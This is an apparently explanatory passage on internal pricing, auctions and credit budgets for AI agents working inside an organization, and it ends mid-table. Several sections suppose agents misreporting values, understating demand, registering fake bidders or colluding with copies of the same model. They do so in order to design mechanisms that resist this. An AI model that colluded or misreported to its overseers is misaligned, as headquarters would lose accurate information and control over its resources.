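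The buyer can face the same problem. Suppose the coding agent could reorganize its code so that every run is worth 10 credits more, which would also raise the best possible gain by 425. The table shows how much of the gain from its own improvement each agent would keep under different pricing rules, before subtracting the cost of making the improvement.

| Pricing rule | Runs before any improvement | Testing agent keeps | Coding agent keeps |
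|---|---|---|---|
| Actual variable cost, updated each week | 40 | 0 | 425 |
| Expected variable cost, fixed in advance | 40 | 400 | 425 |
| Supplier's unchecked cost report | 20 | 212.5 | 106.25 |
| Negotiation with an equal split | 40 | 212.5 | 212.5 |
| Price at cost plus a fee set by the supplier | 40 | 425 | 0 |

The price fixed in advance does best here because the testing agent keeps whatever it saves. But headquarters has to know the cost before the work starts and resist lowering the price once the tool is running. Baldenius notes that such a price fully protects both sides from hold-up but becomes too rigid when headquarters has only rough information about costs. AI organizations may have an advantage over most firms because a program can log the tokens and accelerator time that each test run uses. The log won't show, however, whether a test using less compute would have found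 the same bugs.

Adding a markup to actual cost is a compromise. A flat markup of 5 credits raises the price to 25 and costs the organization only 6.25 credits a week in lost runs. The testing agent earns 187.5 credits a week from this markup, and would earn 25 more if it built the tool, because the lower price would bring more orders. A 25% markup also starts at 5 credits, but it shrinks to 2.5 when the cost falls to 10, so building the tool would reduce the agent's income by about 78 credits a week. Baldenius therefore recommends setting markups as absolute amounts.

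### When negotiation beats cost-based prices

The 1999 model by Baldenius and colleagues compares negotiation with cost reports when divisions face a hold-up problem. A supplying and a buying division first decide how much to invest, while costs and revenues are still uncertain. Both then learn the actual costs and revenues, which the central office can't verify. Finally, either the divisions bargain and the supplier gets a fixed share of the gain, or the supplier quotes a cost and the buyer chooses how much to order. Each manager maximizes their own division's profit.

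If only the supplier can invest, negotiation does better than cost-based pricing as long as the supplier gets at least half of the gain and the value of extra units falls along a straight line or levels off. The table shows why in the straight-line case. The supplier earns the same return on the tool under both rules, because it keeps half of the savings on 45 runs under negotiation and all of the savings on about half as many runs under cost-based pricing. Negotiation does better overall because it also gets the quantity right.

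Negotiation has a larger advantage if only the buyer can invest, because under cost-based pricing a supplier that sees the buyer's valuation rise will quote a higher cost. In the example, the quoted cost rises from 60 to 65, and the coding agent keeps only a quarter of the value of its improvement. With straight-line demand, negotiation remains better even if the supplier takes up to three quarters of the gain.

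There are two important exceptions. The first is when the buyer needs a nearly fixed quantity, as when a release requires exactly 30 security tests. A padded price then barely reduces the quantity, and the supplier gets almost the whole gain, so it has good reason to invest. The second is when the buyer's investment matters most and the supplier can't exaggerate its cost by much, perhaps because a controller would dispute the figure. The price is then close to true cost, so the buyer keeps nearly everything its investment earns, and cost-based pricing beats negotiation no matter how the two sides would have split the gain.

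Chwolka, Martini and Simons (2010), in *The Value of Negotiating Cost-Based Transfer Prices*, study investments in quality and also favor negotiation. In their model, prices at variable cost give the supplier no reason to invest. Full-cost prices give it a strong reason to invest but fail to coordinate the two sides' investments, and negotiation prevents this failure.

These results depend on how much the two sides know. Baldenius asks why the divisions in the 1999 model know each other's costs and revenues but headquarters doesn't. When each side has private information, both shade their offers, and some worthwhile trades don't happen. *Intrafirm Trade Bargaining Power and Specific Investments* (2000) still finds that negotiation generally produces larger gains from trade than cost reports do, while cost reports give the supplier better reasons to invest. Baldenius advises choosing the rule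 that gives more bargaining power to the side with more private information and better investment opportunities, though one side may not have both. Private information also protects an investor somewhat, because a partner that doesn't know how much the investor can afford has to bid carefully.

Among AI agents, hold-up is a more realistic concern for permanent teams with their own budgets and scores than for an agent that exists for a single task. A single-task agent has no later trades over which to recover an investment, so it will underinvest under any of these rules unless somebody assigns it to build the tool. Headquarters can also avoid hold-up by ordering the tool directly, if it can recognize a good one when the testing agent proposes it.

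### What happened when people negotiated

Headquarters may want to step in when negotiations fail. In *The Unintended Consequences of Headquarters' Involvement in Decentralized Transfer Price Negotiations*, Arnold, Elsinger and Rankin (2021) tested the effect of such involvement in a laboratory. Participants played the managers of a production and a sales division and bargained over a good whose transfer could be either profitable or unprofitable for the company. Headquarters stayed out in one condition, could suggest a price in another, and could impose one in a third. When headquarters was involved, the managers agreed less often and decisions about which goods to transfer were worse. These decisions were worst when headquarters could impose a price.

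Arnold and colleagues give several reasons. Managers may feel less responsible for the outcome, and they may expect headquarters to give them a better price than they could negotiate. Headquarters also knows less than the managers and tends to misread why they failed to agree. Rotterdam School of Management (2021) describes a follow-up in which practitioners experienced in transfer pricing read a negotiation scenario and said how willing they would be to concede. According to the school's summary, merely expecting headquarters to intervene leads divisions to agree less often.

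Even an AI agent that doesn't feel responsible for anything can have a reason not to concede. If an orchestrator settles every dispute near the midpoint of the two sides' last offers, an agent that concedes early moves the midpoint against itself. It would be safer to announce that no trade takes place without an agreement, but this works only if headquarters can accept the lost trades.

People also care about how the gains are divided. In *The effect of performance-evaluation schemes on predicted transfer prices*, 129 business students played the managers of a parts division and an assembly division. They predicted the price the managers would agree on but did not bargain, and the analysis used 110 responses. The parts division could sell outside the company for $700, while a price of $500 would give both divisions equal profits. When managers were paid on their own division's profit, students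 playing the parts manager predicted prices closer to $500 if the company's leadership encouraged good relations between divisions.

The same article cites a 2002 experiment by Kachelmeier and Towry in which negotiators gave up profit for fairness when they bargained face to face. The researchers attributed this to the humanizing effect of face-to-face contact compared with negotiating by computer. AI agents bargain in text, so the way people split profits face to face is a poor guide to how agents would split them.

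### Market prices with an internal discount

If the supplier also sells to outsiders, headquarters can base the internal price on what they pay. *External and Internal Pricing in Multidivisional Firms* (Baldenius and Reichelstein, 2006) cites surveys in which between 30% and 45% of firms used market-based prices. Many subtracted an internal discount, which ranged from 5% to 40% in one set of companies. Firms usually justify these discounts on the grounds that selling internally costs less. The paper shows that a discount can make sense even if internal and external sales cost the same, because a supplier with few competitors charges outsiders more than marginal cost.

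Suppose the testing agent has capacity for 40 runs and can also sell them to other companies, which together buy (140 − p)/2 runs at a price of p credits. If all buyers pay the same price, a price of 80 fills the capacity, with 30 runs going outside and 10 to the coding agent. This is a poor use of the equipment because the last outside run adds only about 20 credits of revenue, while another run for the coding agent would be worth almost 80. The outside run adds so little because the testing agent has to lower the price on all the others to sell it.

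If headquarters now requires a 40% internal discount, the testing agent raises its outside price to 100, the coding agent pays 60, and each group gets 20 runs. Outside revenue plus internal value rises from 3,300 credits to 3,600, while production costs stay the same. The testing agent has no reason to change its price, because a lower one would bring more orders than it could fill and a higher one would reduce its profit. The right discount is 1/ε, where ε is the percentage by which outside sales fall when the outside price rises by 1%. At an outside price of 100, ε is 2.5, which gives a discount of 40%.

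The method is much less reliable when capacity is plentiful. Suppose the coding agent needs exactly 40 runs and would pay up to 100 credits for each. Without a discount, the testing agent charges everyone 100 credits. With a 20% discount, it raises the outside price to 112 to recover part of what it loses internally. Its outside sales fall from 20 runs to 14 and its outside profit falls from 1,600 credits to 1,288, while the coding agent buys the same 40 runs. Baldenius and Reichelstein prove that when there is spare capacity and headquarters doesn't know the supplier's costs, no rule based on the outside price always leads to the best quantities. A discount can come close if the outside market is much larger than the internal one, because the supplier would then lose too much outside profit by distorting its price.

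### Two-part charges and dual prices

A two-part charge separates the fixed cost from the price of a run. The coding agent pays 800 credits a week for access and 20 credits for each run. The access fee is the same however many runs the agent buys, so the agent still buys 40. It keeps a gain of 800 credits, and the testing agent breaks even.

It is hard to decide who should set the fee. If the testing agent can set it, Baldenius and colleagues show that it will price runs at cost and take the whole gain through the fee. The coding agent will then buy the right number of runs but have no reason to invest. If the two sides negotiate the fee before the testing agent quotes its price per run, the testing agent will still quote too high a price. With several buyers, headquarters also has to divide the fee. If it does so by last week's use, each run raises the buyer's fee for the next week, so the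 fixed cost again becomes part of the price of a run. Harvard and MIT eventually settled on something close to a two-part charge. According to Wyatt, Harvard guaranteed MIT a minimum purchase each year and got about 60% off MIT's local rates, while paying for its own communications and user support.

Dual pricing avoids the argument over the fee by charging the buyer one price and crediting the supplier with another. Headquarters might charge the coding agent 20 credits per run and credit the testing agent with 40, its full cost per run when it does 40 runs. The coding agent buys the right quantity, the testing agent covers its costs, and headquarters absorbs the difference of 800 credits. But the two agents' accounts show a combined gain of 1,600 credits, while the organization has gained only 800 after fixed cost. If the testing agent's credit follows its reported costs, the testing agent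 also has little reason to keep them down.

Dual prices also reward collusion. A forty-first run is worth 19 credits to the coding agent, so buying it at 20 loses the coding agent 1 credit but earns the testing agent 20. If the two agents can return favors, they jointly gain from every run that has any value, and they will go up to 50 runs. The organization's gain before fixed cost then falls from 1,600 credits to 1,500. Two copies of the same model that can exchange messages could find this arrangement fairly easily, so dual prices need a limit on the number of runs or a check on their purpose.

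### Which rule for which resource

For tokens bought from a model provider, headquarters can pass on the price the company pays, including any volume discount, because there are no internal supplier's costs to estimate. This goes wrong mainly when the company has already paid for more tokens than it will use. An extra token then costs it nothing, so charging the list price discourages useful work without saving the company money.

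Owned accelerators have high fixed costs and cost little extra to run, so the full-cost spiral is the main danger. For day-to-day use, the price should be the cost of electricity and wear plus the shadow price, which headquarters can estimate from past demand or find by letting agents bid. For decisions about how much capacity to own, *Pricing Computer Services Under Alternative Control Structures* (1996) finds that charging the marginal cost of capacity is often best, and better than recovering total cost or running the computers as a profit center. This result assumes users have no private information.

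Full cost can be a sound basis for internal prices when teams reserve accelerators long in advance. *Decentralized capacity management and internal pricing* (Dutta and Reichelstein, 2010) describes an efficient arrangement in which the supplying division is responsible for its own investments and charges the other division the full historical cost of capacity. A team that asks for 500 accelerators for the next two years should be charged their full cost, because the company can still decide not to buy them. Once the company owns them, any team that can use an idle hour should get it at a low price.

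For test runs, headquarters should fix the price in advance at the variable cost it has measured and pay for the test environment from its own budget. When the equipment is fully booked, headquarters should add a shadow price and keep the income from it. Negotiation is worth the trouble only when long-lived teams trade something specialized whose cost nobody outside those teams can judge.

An hour of human review costs the company the work the engineer would otherwise have done, including reviews for other agents. The engineer's salary is the wrong starting point for the price, since the company pays it whatever the engineer does that day. When agents ask for eleven hours of review and only four are available, the cost of an hour may be several times the hourly wage. Headquarters can't get that figure from the agents or from payroll, so it will probably do better to reserve time for the reviews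 it considers essential and price only the rest.

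## Setting prices by auction

When accelerators or test machines are fully booked, the right price includes a shadow price that cost records don't contain. Headquarters can try to estimate it by auctioning hours on them. This works well only if agents benefit from bidding what the hours are worth to them, which depends on how the auction turns bids into payments.

### Google's clock auction

In the experimental market that Stokely and colleagues described in 2009, Google gave its engineering teams budgets in internal dollars. The teams could buy, sell and trade capacity with one another and with the company. Each type of resource in each cluster of machines, such as the memory in one cluster, formed a separate pool with its own price.

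Teams bid for bundles because processors are of little use without memory and disk in the same place. A bid listed one or more bundles that would suit the team equally well, and the most the team would pay for any one of them. For example, a team could ask for the same set of machines in either of two clusters. To sell, a team entered negative quantities and the least it would accept.

Google set each pool's reserve price, the lowest price it would accept, by multiplying the pool's cost by a weight that rose with congestion. The weight was above 1 for overused pools and at most 1 for underused ones. It rose steeply only as a pool got crowded, because Google wanted teams to leave clusters that were 99% full but didn't care whether they chose one that was 40% or 15% full. Google also limited the ratio between the highest and lowest weights, so that congestion wouldn't have too much effect on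 what teams could buy with their initial budgets.

The final prices came from a simulated *ascending clock auction*, in which prices start low and rise over successive rounds. In each round, a program found the cheapest bundle that each team would accept at current prices. If that bundle cost more than the team's limit, the team dropped out for the round. The program then totaled demand for each pool and raised the price wherever demand exceeded supply, with larger increases for larger shortages, up to a maximum step. The auction ended when no pool was short, and every winner in a pool paid the same price per unit.

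Suppose the East and West clusters each have 80 processors for sale, at a cost of 10 credits each. East is crowded and has a weight of 1.5, while West has a weight of 0.8, so the clock starts at 15 credits in East and 8 in West. Team A wants 60 processors in either cluster and would pay up to 900 credits. The program assigns it to West, where they cost 480. Team B wants 70 processors in East and would pay 1,400 credits, and team C wants 50 in East and would pay 900. B and C together want 120 processors in East, so the price there rises. If it goes up by 1 credit per round, C drops out at 19 and the auction ends. B pays 1,330 credits, and 10 processors in East stay unsold because teams get a whole bundle or nothing.

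This procedure is fast, taking a few minutes with around 100 bidders and 100 resources, even with unoptimized code. But it only searches for prices at which no pool is short, so another allocation may have a higher total value. It's also certain to end only if each participant either only buys or only sells. When teams swap one resource for another, prices can in rare cases keep rising forever.

### What happened in Google's six auctions

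Google ran six auctions over several months. Prices rose in crowded clusters, and a number of groups moved to less crowded ones, including several large teams that sold their capacity in the most expensive clusters. Most bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Other teams paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, although capacity was much cheaper elsewhere. Moving an application takes engineering work, and each team could weigh that work against the price without convincing anyone at headquarters. Stokely and colleagues report significant improvements in overall utilization but give no before-and-after figures, and there was no comparison group outside the market.

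For the last three auctions, they also measured the bid premium, which is the difference between each winning bid and the price the team paid or received, divided by that price. In the example above, B's premium is 70/1,330, or about 0.053.

| Auction | Median premium | Mean premium | Trades settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of the three | 0.0092 | 0.0614 | 58.9% |
| Second | 0.0025 | 0.2078 | 88.2% |
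| Third | 0.0009 | 0.0202 | 50.0% |

The median fell to less than a tenth of a percent as teams got used to market prices. The mean varied more, partly because some sellers entered very low minimum prices and trusted competition to get them a fair price. The share of trades that settled showed no trend.

The falling median is a good sign about the teams' forecasts, but it probably also means their bids revealed little about value. A buyer's limit was supposed to be the most it would pay, so if buyers had bid truthfully, many winners' limits would have been well above the market price. Google displayed provisional prices while bidding was open, so a team could enter the current price plus a small margin. The auction could still balance supply and demand, but headquarters couldn't use the bids to tell which teams would suffer most if capacity shrank.

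Teams also got better at arbitrage, and growing price differences between resources gave them more chances to profit from one auction to the next. Google responded by designing a stricter internal budgeting process to encourage sharing and thrift and "to discourage hoarding and overestimating". Stokely and colleagues don't say how common any of this was. Bidders' gaming is more fully documented for Mirage, a computing auction that allocated time on a shared network of sensors.

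### Why a uniform price rewards asking for less

Arbitrage requires several auctions, but a large buyer can gain from a false bid in a single one. Suppose headquarters sells two blocks of accelerator time. Agent A values its first block at 90 credits and its second at 60. Agent B wants only one block and values it at 50. Each block sells for the highest losing bid.

If both bid truthfully, A wins both blocks. B's losing bid sets the price at 50, so A pays 100 credits for blocks worth 150 and gains 50. If A instead asks for only one block, each agent gets one. No bid loses, so the price is zero and A gains 90. But the total value of the blocks falls from 150 to 140, because B gets a block that is worth more to A.

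A clock auction has the same weakness. As the price starts to rise, A can cut its demand from two blocks to one, and the clock stops immediately. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) describes another common rule, under which everyone pays the lowest winning bid. Here A's own bid of 60 would set the price, so A would want to lower that bid to just above 50. If A knows B's bid, it still wins both blocks and no value is lost, but if it guesses too low, B gets the second block.

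A reserve price makes holding back less attractive. With a reserve of 45 credits, A gains 45 by asking for one block and 50 by bidding truthfully. Any reserve between 40 and 60 works in this example. Below 40, A still does better by holding back, and above 60, a block sits idle. But to find that range, headquarters has to know roughly what the blocks are worth, which the auction was supposed to reveal.

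Having many buyers helps more, because when 100 similar bidders compete for a pool, one that holds back barely changes the price and loses a useful block. Google's market had about 100 bidders in total, but some were large teams, and they were spread over about 100 pools. An AI organization with three agents is much closer to the two-block example.

### Charging agents for what others lose

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the reason to hold back. It is named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Headquarters asks all agents for their values, chooses the allocation with the highest reported total, and charges each agent for what its presence costs the others:

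payment by A = (the others' best total without A) − (the others' total in the chosen allocation)

Without A, B would get a block worth 50. When A wins both blocks, B gets nothing, so A pays 50 − 0 = 50 and has a net gain of 100. If A asks for only one block, B gets the other, as it would have without A, so A pays nothing and gains 90. Telling the truth therefore earns A 10 more credits, which is the total value that would be lost if B got the second block.

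Exaggerating doesn't help either. If B claims that a block is worth 70 credits to it, it wins one and has to pay 60 credits, the value that A loses. The block is worth only 50 to B, so B ends up 10 credits worse off.

This works in general because A's value minus its payment equals A's value plus the others' reported values, minus a number that A can't influence. A therefore does best when the sum of its true value and the others' reported values is as high as possible. Headquarters picks the allocation with the highest reported sum, so A gets its best outcome by reporting its true values, whatever the others report.

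VCG payments are a poor measure of what extra capacity is worth. A pays an average of 25 credits per block, but a third block would go to B and add 50 credits of value. The uniform price of 50 equals that value, provided the bids are honest. Under VCG, headquarters has to calculate this shadow price from the reported values, which is easy once it has them.

### The same idea inside a firm

*Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) develops the idea for organizations. In its model, a head coordinates several semi-autonomous subunits and relies on their reports. Each manager receives their own subunit's profit plus the profit that the head expects the other subunits to make, given all the reports, minus a fixed charge. Managers then have reason both to report accurately and to run their subunits well, even if the head has no way to check the reports.

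Ordinary profit sharing also gives managers a common goal, but it lowers each manager's pay when others make mistakes. Under Groves's rule, a manager's pay depends on what the others report but not on how well they then do their work. If the coding agent botches a release after an honest report, the research agent's score doesn't fall. When the head allocates a scarce resource, the payments amount to prices, but each subunit generally faces a different price and even a different formula for calculating it.

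*Incentives in a Divisionalized Firm* (Groves and Loeb, 1979) turned this into a way to score divisions. If a division's report doesn't change headquarters' decision, its score is its own profit. If the report changes the decision, headquarters subtracts the other divisions' resulting loss of profit, as those divisions reported it. In the two-block example, A's score would be 150 − 50 = 100. Each division does best by reporting truthfully, whatever the others report.

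The proposal is theoretical and assumes that managers know their own divisions perfectly and don't shirk. *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard* drops the second assumption. It finds that a reinterpreted version of the scheme still works when managers dislike effort, at least if outcomes don't depend on chance, while profit sharing generally doesn't.

Headquarters should also check whether its subunits have any reason to lie. *Asymmetric Information, Incentives and Intrafirm Resource Allocation* objects that in much of this literature the managers have none. If they don't care how much of the resource they get, headquarters can simply ask them. It can also simply ask an AI agent whose score and training don't depend on its share of the accelerators.

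### What truthful bidding costs

Stokely and colleagues rejected VCG for Google because it was generally too hard to compute and didn't produce uniform prices. To run VCG, headquarters has to find the best allocation with everybody included, then repeat the calculation for each winner with that winner left out. This is easy for two identical blocks, but with bundles the number of possible combinations grows very quickly.

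Settling for a nearly optimal allocation to save computation can destroy the guarantee that truthful bidding is the best strategy, because an agent may gain by misreporting to steer the approximation in its favor. It is safer to limit the possible allocations in advance and find the exact best among them. *Inference Auctions* (2026) does this for users who bid for faster processing of their requests to a language model. It considers only a restricted class of schedules, for which all the VCG payments can be calculated quickly. Truthful bidding remains the best strategy, although a better schedule may exist outside the class.

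VCG also requires agents to report a lot of information. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) notes that when VCG allocates a single divisible resource, each agent has to submit a value for every share it might receive. The research agent would have to say what 100 hours are worth, what 450 are worth, and so on up to 1,000. If it also needs test runs, it has to value combinations of hours and test runs.

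Collusion is a more serious problem for AI agents. Suppose A has a training run that needs both blocks and is worth 150 credits, while one block alone is worth nothing to it. B and C each want one block and value it at 50. If everyone bids truthfully, A wins and pays 100. If B and C instead each claim that a block is worth 150, they win and pay nothing, because removing either one would not increase the total value the other bidders claim to receive. The total value actually produced falls from 150 to 100. C might even be a helper that B registered as a separate bidder, a trick that also works against dominant resource fairness.

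VCG payments also don't sum to zero among the agents. In the two-block example, A's 50 credits have to go to headquarters. If headquarters passed them on to B, B could claim that its block was worth 59, lose as before, and collect 59. If the payments were in money, giving them up would be a real cost to the agents, but credits are only a way of keeping score. Groves points out that when payments serve as "success indicators", they don't need to add up to any fixed share of the organization's profit.

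When agents trade with each other, headquarters may have to add credits. If a test run costs the testing agent 20 credits and is worth 50 to the coding agent, VCG charges the coding agent 20 and pays the testing agent 50. Headquarters covers the difference of 30, much as it does with dual prices, and the two agents have the same incentive to collude. If the coding agent claims the run is worth 500, the testing agent receives 500.

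Finally, the guarantee assumes that agents value the credits they don't spend. Suppose unspent credits expire on Friday and B has 500 left, with nothing else to buy. B will claim that a block is worth 500 and pay 60 for it, and the total value again falls to 140. Agents therefore need something to save for, or a score that includes unspent credits.

### Simulated markets with programmed bidders

In *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) tested how much bidders could gain by lying. They simulated agents competing for AI services that had deadlines and ran on devices, nearby servers and cloud machines. The agents followed programmed strategies and were not language models. For one agent at a time, they tried a range of false reports and looked for the one that raised the agent's true gain the most. They repeated this at 20 levels of competition,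 varying the number of agents from 8 to 90 and capacity from 10% to 100% of normal.

When services depended on one another in a simple tree, no agent could gain from any of these false reports under VCG at any of the 20 levels. The researchers then added one link, so that two groups of services overlapped. Their simple allocation procedure now missed the best allocation at 13 of the 20 levels, and with the same payment formula, lying became profitable at exactly those levels.

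They also tested a market that set prices by raising them where demand exceeded supply. On the tree, lying was profitable at 12 of the 20 levels. The share of runs in which some agent could profit from lying rose from 4% at full capacity to 94% at a tenth of capacity. The most profitable lie was usually to overstate values by 10–30%, whereas A in the two-block example gained by understating its demand. The lies differ because this market stopped adjusting prices after 15 steps, even if demand still exceeded supply, and then gave priority to agents that reported the largest gains. Google's clock kept running until no pool was short, so it didn't need such a tiebreaker.

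In a simpler method that did about as well, headquarters posts a price, agents accept or decline it, and headquarters adjusts it each round according to demand. No one has to report a value. When demand was high, this method beat the price-search market in four of six setups, even though the agents in that market reported their values truthfully. At medium demand, the price-search market won in all six. For accelerator time that is always oversubscribed, a posted price that adjusts every few hours may be good enough.

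An auction can also work despite some dishonesty if competition is strong. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so a bidder gains only if it bids below its value. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) studies such auctions for user prompts. The winning agent answers the prompt and receives a reward that depends on the quality of its answer. Low bids reduce the total value only when agents understate their values unequally and this changes who wins. For example, if an agent that values a prompt at 100 bids 80 and an agent that values it at 90 bids 85, the agent with the lower value wins.

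In the worst case, first-price auctions achieve only 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total value. The guarantee improves if there is always a strong runner-up. If the second-highest value is always at least a fraction α of the average highest value, the auction achieves at least

(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best total. With α = 0.5, that is about 82%.

In simulation, the auction did much better than these guarantees. The simulation used more than 30,000 prompts and records of how well 110 language models had answered them. Trivedi and colleagues computed the bids instead of having the models choose them, using strategies under which no bidder could gain much by changing its strategy. The auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible value, and still 98.8% when they looked for a particularly bad set of strategies. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average record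 achieved 89.4%.

Part of this advantage arises because each simulated bidder knew its own estimated value for the specific prompt, and the researchers scored the outcome with those same estimates. A real agent that misjudges its own abilities would do worse.

Competition mattered a lot in small groups. Among four similar general-purpose models, the winner bid 12.3% below its value on average, and the auction lost 0.4% of the best total. With one strong generalist and three weak or specialized models, the winner bid 29.1% below its value and the loss was 5.1%. In a group with two generalists, the loss was 0.8%. Headquarters can create similar pressure by entering its own model, which bids exactly what the prompt is worth to it.

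### Workflows run by sequential auctions

In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, agents buy and resell unfinished work. Language models did the work, but because they are poor judges of their own costs and chances of success, a small neural network for each agent learned from experience what to bid.

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* found that the market in a simulated translation task failed without competition. When there was only one agent for each possible translation step, a buyer with no rival learned to bid almost nothing, so the agent before it earned too little to cover its costs and left the market. That removed a buyer from an earlier step, and eventually the whole chain collapsed. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, kept sellers in the market only with subsidies. At one step, the subsidy was $0.88 for a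 job worth $1. With four competing agents per step, the market worked under all the auction rules and learning methods tested. The speech-recognition company has only one agent of each kind, so it would start with the setup that collapsed.

The learning method also made a large difference. The 73.4% success rate in the simulated research service came from a method that adjusted bids according to whether the agent had just won or lost. A standard reinforcement learning method reached only 40.0%, less than a single agent achieved alone. The standard method compared each profit with the agent's past average, so as competition grew and margins shrank, it treated even successful higher bids as failures. As a result, its agents bid too low.

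On hard math problems, the researchers compared an auction, in which agents bid to write, check, revise or submit a solution, with a central controller, a language model prompted to decide when to revise. The auction solved 74.8% of the problems and the controller solved 72.6%, with a similar number of revisions. But the auction's estimates of value came from training, while the controller had only its instructions, so training may explain the difference.

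The market wasn't always worth its cost. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, it answered 85.0% correctly and a single agent using the same model answered 84.8% correctly, but the market cost about eight times as much. Most of the extra cost came from a central language model that rated how useful each agent would be at each step. The bidding networks relied on these ratings, so the system still depended on a central judge.

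### Language models as bidders

When language models do choose the bids, a truthful auction doesn't guarantee truthful bids. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran VCG auctions for a single item among three bidders. With one item, VCG is the same as a second-price auction, so the bidder with the highest value, 90, should have bid exactly 90. Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did so in only one of 30, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. The highest-value bidder won every time with both models, partly because the next-highest value was only 65. A bid of 75 would have lost to a rival bidding 85.

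Language models also make different bidding errors from people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in auctions that economists had already run with people. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid more than the item is worth to them, while most of the models that made errors bid less. But both people and models generally came closer to the right bid in ascending clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully even when a sealed-bid auction was only described as a clock. Headquarters could therefore use a clock even for a small auction, since an agent only has to decide whether it still wants the item at the current price.

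The one reasoning model in the study, GPT-5-mini, bid almost exactly as theory predicts wherever it produced usable data. It bid its true value in second-price auctions and less than its true value in first-price auctions, where bidding lower is more profitable. Shah and colleagues didn't test auctions in which one bidder wants several units, but a model this good at finding the most profitable bid would probably also discover that it can gain by asking for one block instead of two. Better models may therefore make VCG more reliable but uniform-price auctions among a few large agents less reliable.

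## Budgets and rewards for subunits

Truthful bidding, like any other use of an internal price, depends on agents valuing the credits they don't spend. A price changes a subunit's behavior only through the subunit's budget or score. Suppose headquarters charges a research agent 3 credits per accelerator hour, but refills the agent's account whenever it runs low and scores the agent only on its experiments. The agent will then use as many hours as it would if they were free.

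Let V(x) be what x hours add to an agent's score before any charge, and let p be the price. Each credit spent lowers the score by w, and one more credit in the account would raise it by μ. The agent buys hours until

V′(x) = (w + μ) × p

With the refilled account, w and μ are both zero, so the agent keeps buying until another hour is worth nothing to it. If the score counts each credit at face value (w = 1) and the budget is generous (μ = 0), the agent stops when another hour would add 3 credits. Hours go where they add most only if w + μ is the same for every agent. An agent with a tight budget has a high μ, so it gives up hours that would add more than some of the hours an agent with a looser budget buys.

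### Designing the credit budget

Suppose headquarters issues 3,000 credits a week, which expire on Sunday and can be spent only on the 1,000 accelerator hours. Every agent spends all its credits, so the price settles at 3 credits an hour, whatever the hours are worth. Issuing 6,000 credits would double the price and change nothing else. An agent with a third of the credits gets a third of the hours, so this market works as a quota, and headquarters can't use the price to decide whether to rent more machines. Expiring credits are more useful when agents can spend them on several things, because agents can then choose between accelerator hours and human review.

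Headquarters should allocate the initial credits according to the priority of each agent's task. If it allocates them according to requests, agents will inflate their requests for credits instead of their requests for hours.

If agents can save credits, the coding agent can spend little in quiet weeks and a lot before a release. But every agent may save for the same week, or one may build up enough credits to crowd out the rest. Limiting balances or gradually removing old credits reduces both risks. Mirage, the sensor-network auction, taxed savings.

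Loans help with large, indivisible jobs. If the research agent gets 1,000 credits a week and needs 900 hours at 3 credits each, it has to borrow 1,700 credits or persuade its colleagues one by one to help, as researchers at Google Brain had to. But an agent created for one task may no longer exist when the loan is due, so the debt should pass to the team or orchestrator that created the agent.

Headquarters also has to decide what to do with the credits it collects. If it divides them equally among the three agents, each agent gets back one of every three credits it spends, so a price of 3 credits per hour works like a price of 2. With 100 agents, the refund would be only 0.03 credits per hour. The simplest option is to cancel the credits and issue new ones on a schedule that purchases can't affect.

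If headquarters sets a subunit's budget for next week at what it spent this week, a subunit that saves credits gets a smaller budget. A research agent with credits for 600 hours but useful work for only 450 then has a reason to waste the other 150. Rewarding the agent for saving credits removes that reason, but too large a reward discourages useful work. If the agent earns 1 point for each credit of value it produces and 2 points for each credit it saves, it will turn down an hour worth 5 credits at a price of 3, because saving the 3 credits earns 6 points. And if headquarters measures results poorly, an agent that saves its credits and does little work may look efficient.

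### Own results or everyone's

The usual score for a subunit that trades is its own surplus, which is the value it produces plus the credits it earns, minus what it spends. In *Negotiated Transfer Pricing and Divisional vs. Firm-Wide Performance Evaluation* (Anctil and Dutta, 1999), two division managers negotiate over trade, and each can make a costly investment that raises the trade's value. Managers paid only on divisional profit invest too little, because of hold-up. Pay based only on the firm's profit can lead to the right investments, but it makes each manager's income depend on events in the other division. Managers who dislike risk need compensation for that, so the best contract in the model mixes the two measures.

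The testing agent's tool from the example of hold-up shows how a mixture works. The tool costs 300 credits and raises the joint gain by 425, of which the testing agent keeps 212.5. Building it lowers the agent's own surplus by 87.5 and raises the organization's by 125. If a fraction m of the score comes from the organization's result and the rest from the agent's own surplus, the agent builds the tool when

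125m − 87.5(1 − m) > 0

which requires m to be above about 0.41.

An AI agent doesn't need extra pay for bearing risk, so Anctil and Dutta's reason for a mixture may not apply to it. But a joint score makes it harder to learn which behavior helped. Suppose a new testing habit adds 5 credits per run of the whole project, while unrelated causes make the project's result vary with a standard deviation of 100 credits. The expected difference would reach two standard errors only after about 3,200 runs with the habit and 3,200 without it. On a narrower score with a standard deviation of 10, 32 runs of each kind would be enough. A joint score is more practical if headquarters can easily rerun projects.

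### Difference rewards and Shapley shares

A *difference reward* keeps the organization's goal but removes much of this noise. It scores an agent on the organization's result minus the result the organization would have had without that agent. The agent can't change the second number by working differently on its task, so whatever raises its score also raises the organization's result. Groves and Loeb's scores for divisions use a similar subtraction.

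A *Shapley share*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the whole result among the agents. Imagine that the agents join the project one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for what it adds when it joins. Its share is the average over all possible orders. If R(C) is the result that a group C achieves and n is the number of agents, agent i's share is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [R(C with i) − R(C)]

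where the sum runs over every group C that doesn't include i.

Suppose the coding agent alone can produce a release worth 60 credits. Testing adds 40 credits to the release's value and research adds 20, but neither is worth anything without the code.

| Agent | Difference reward | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
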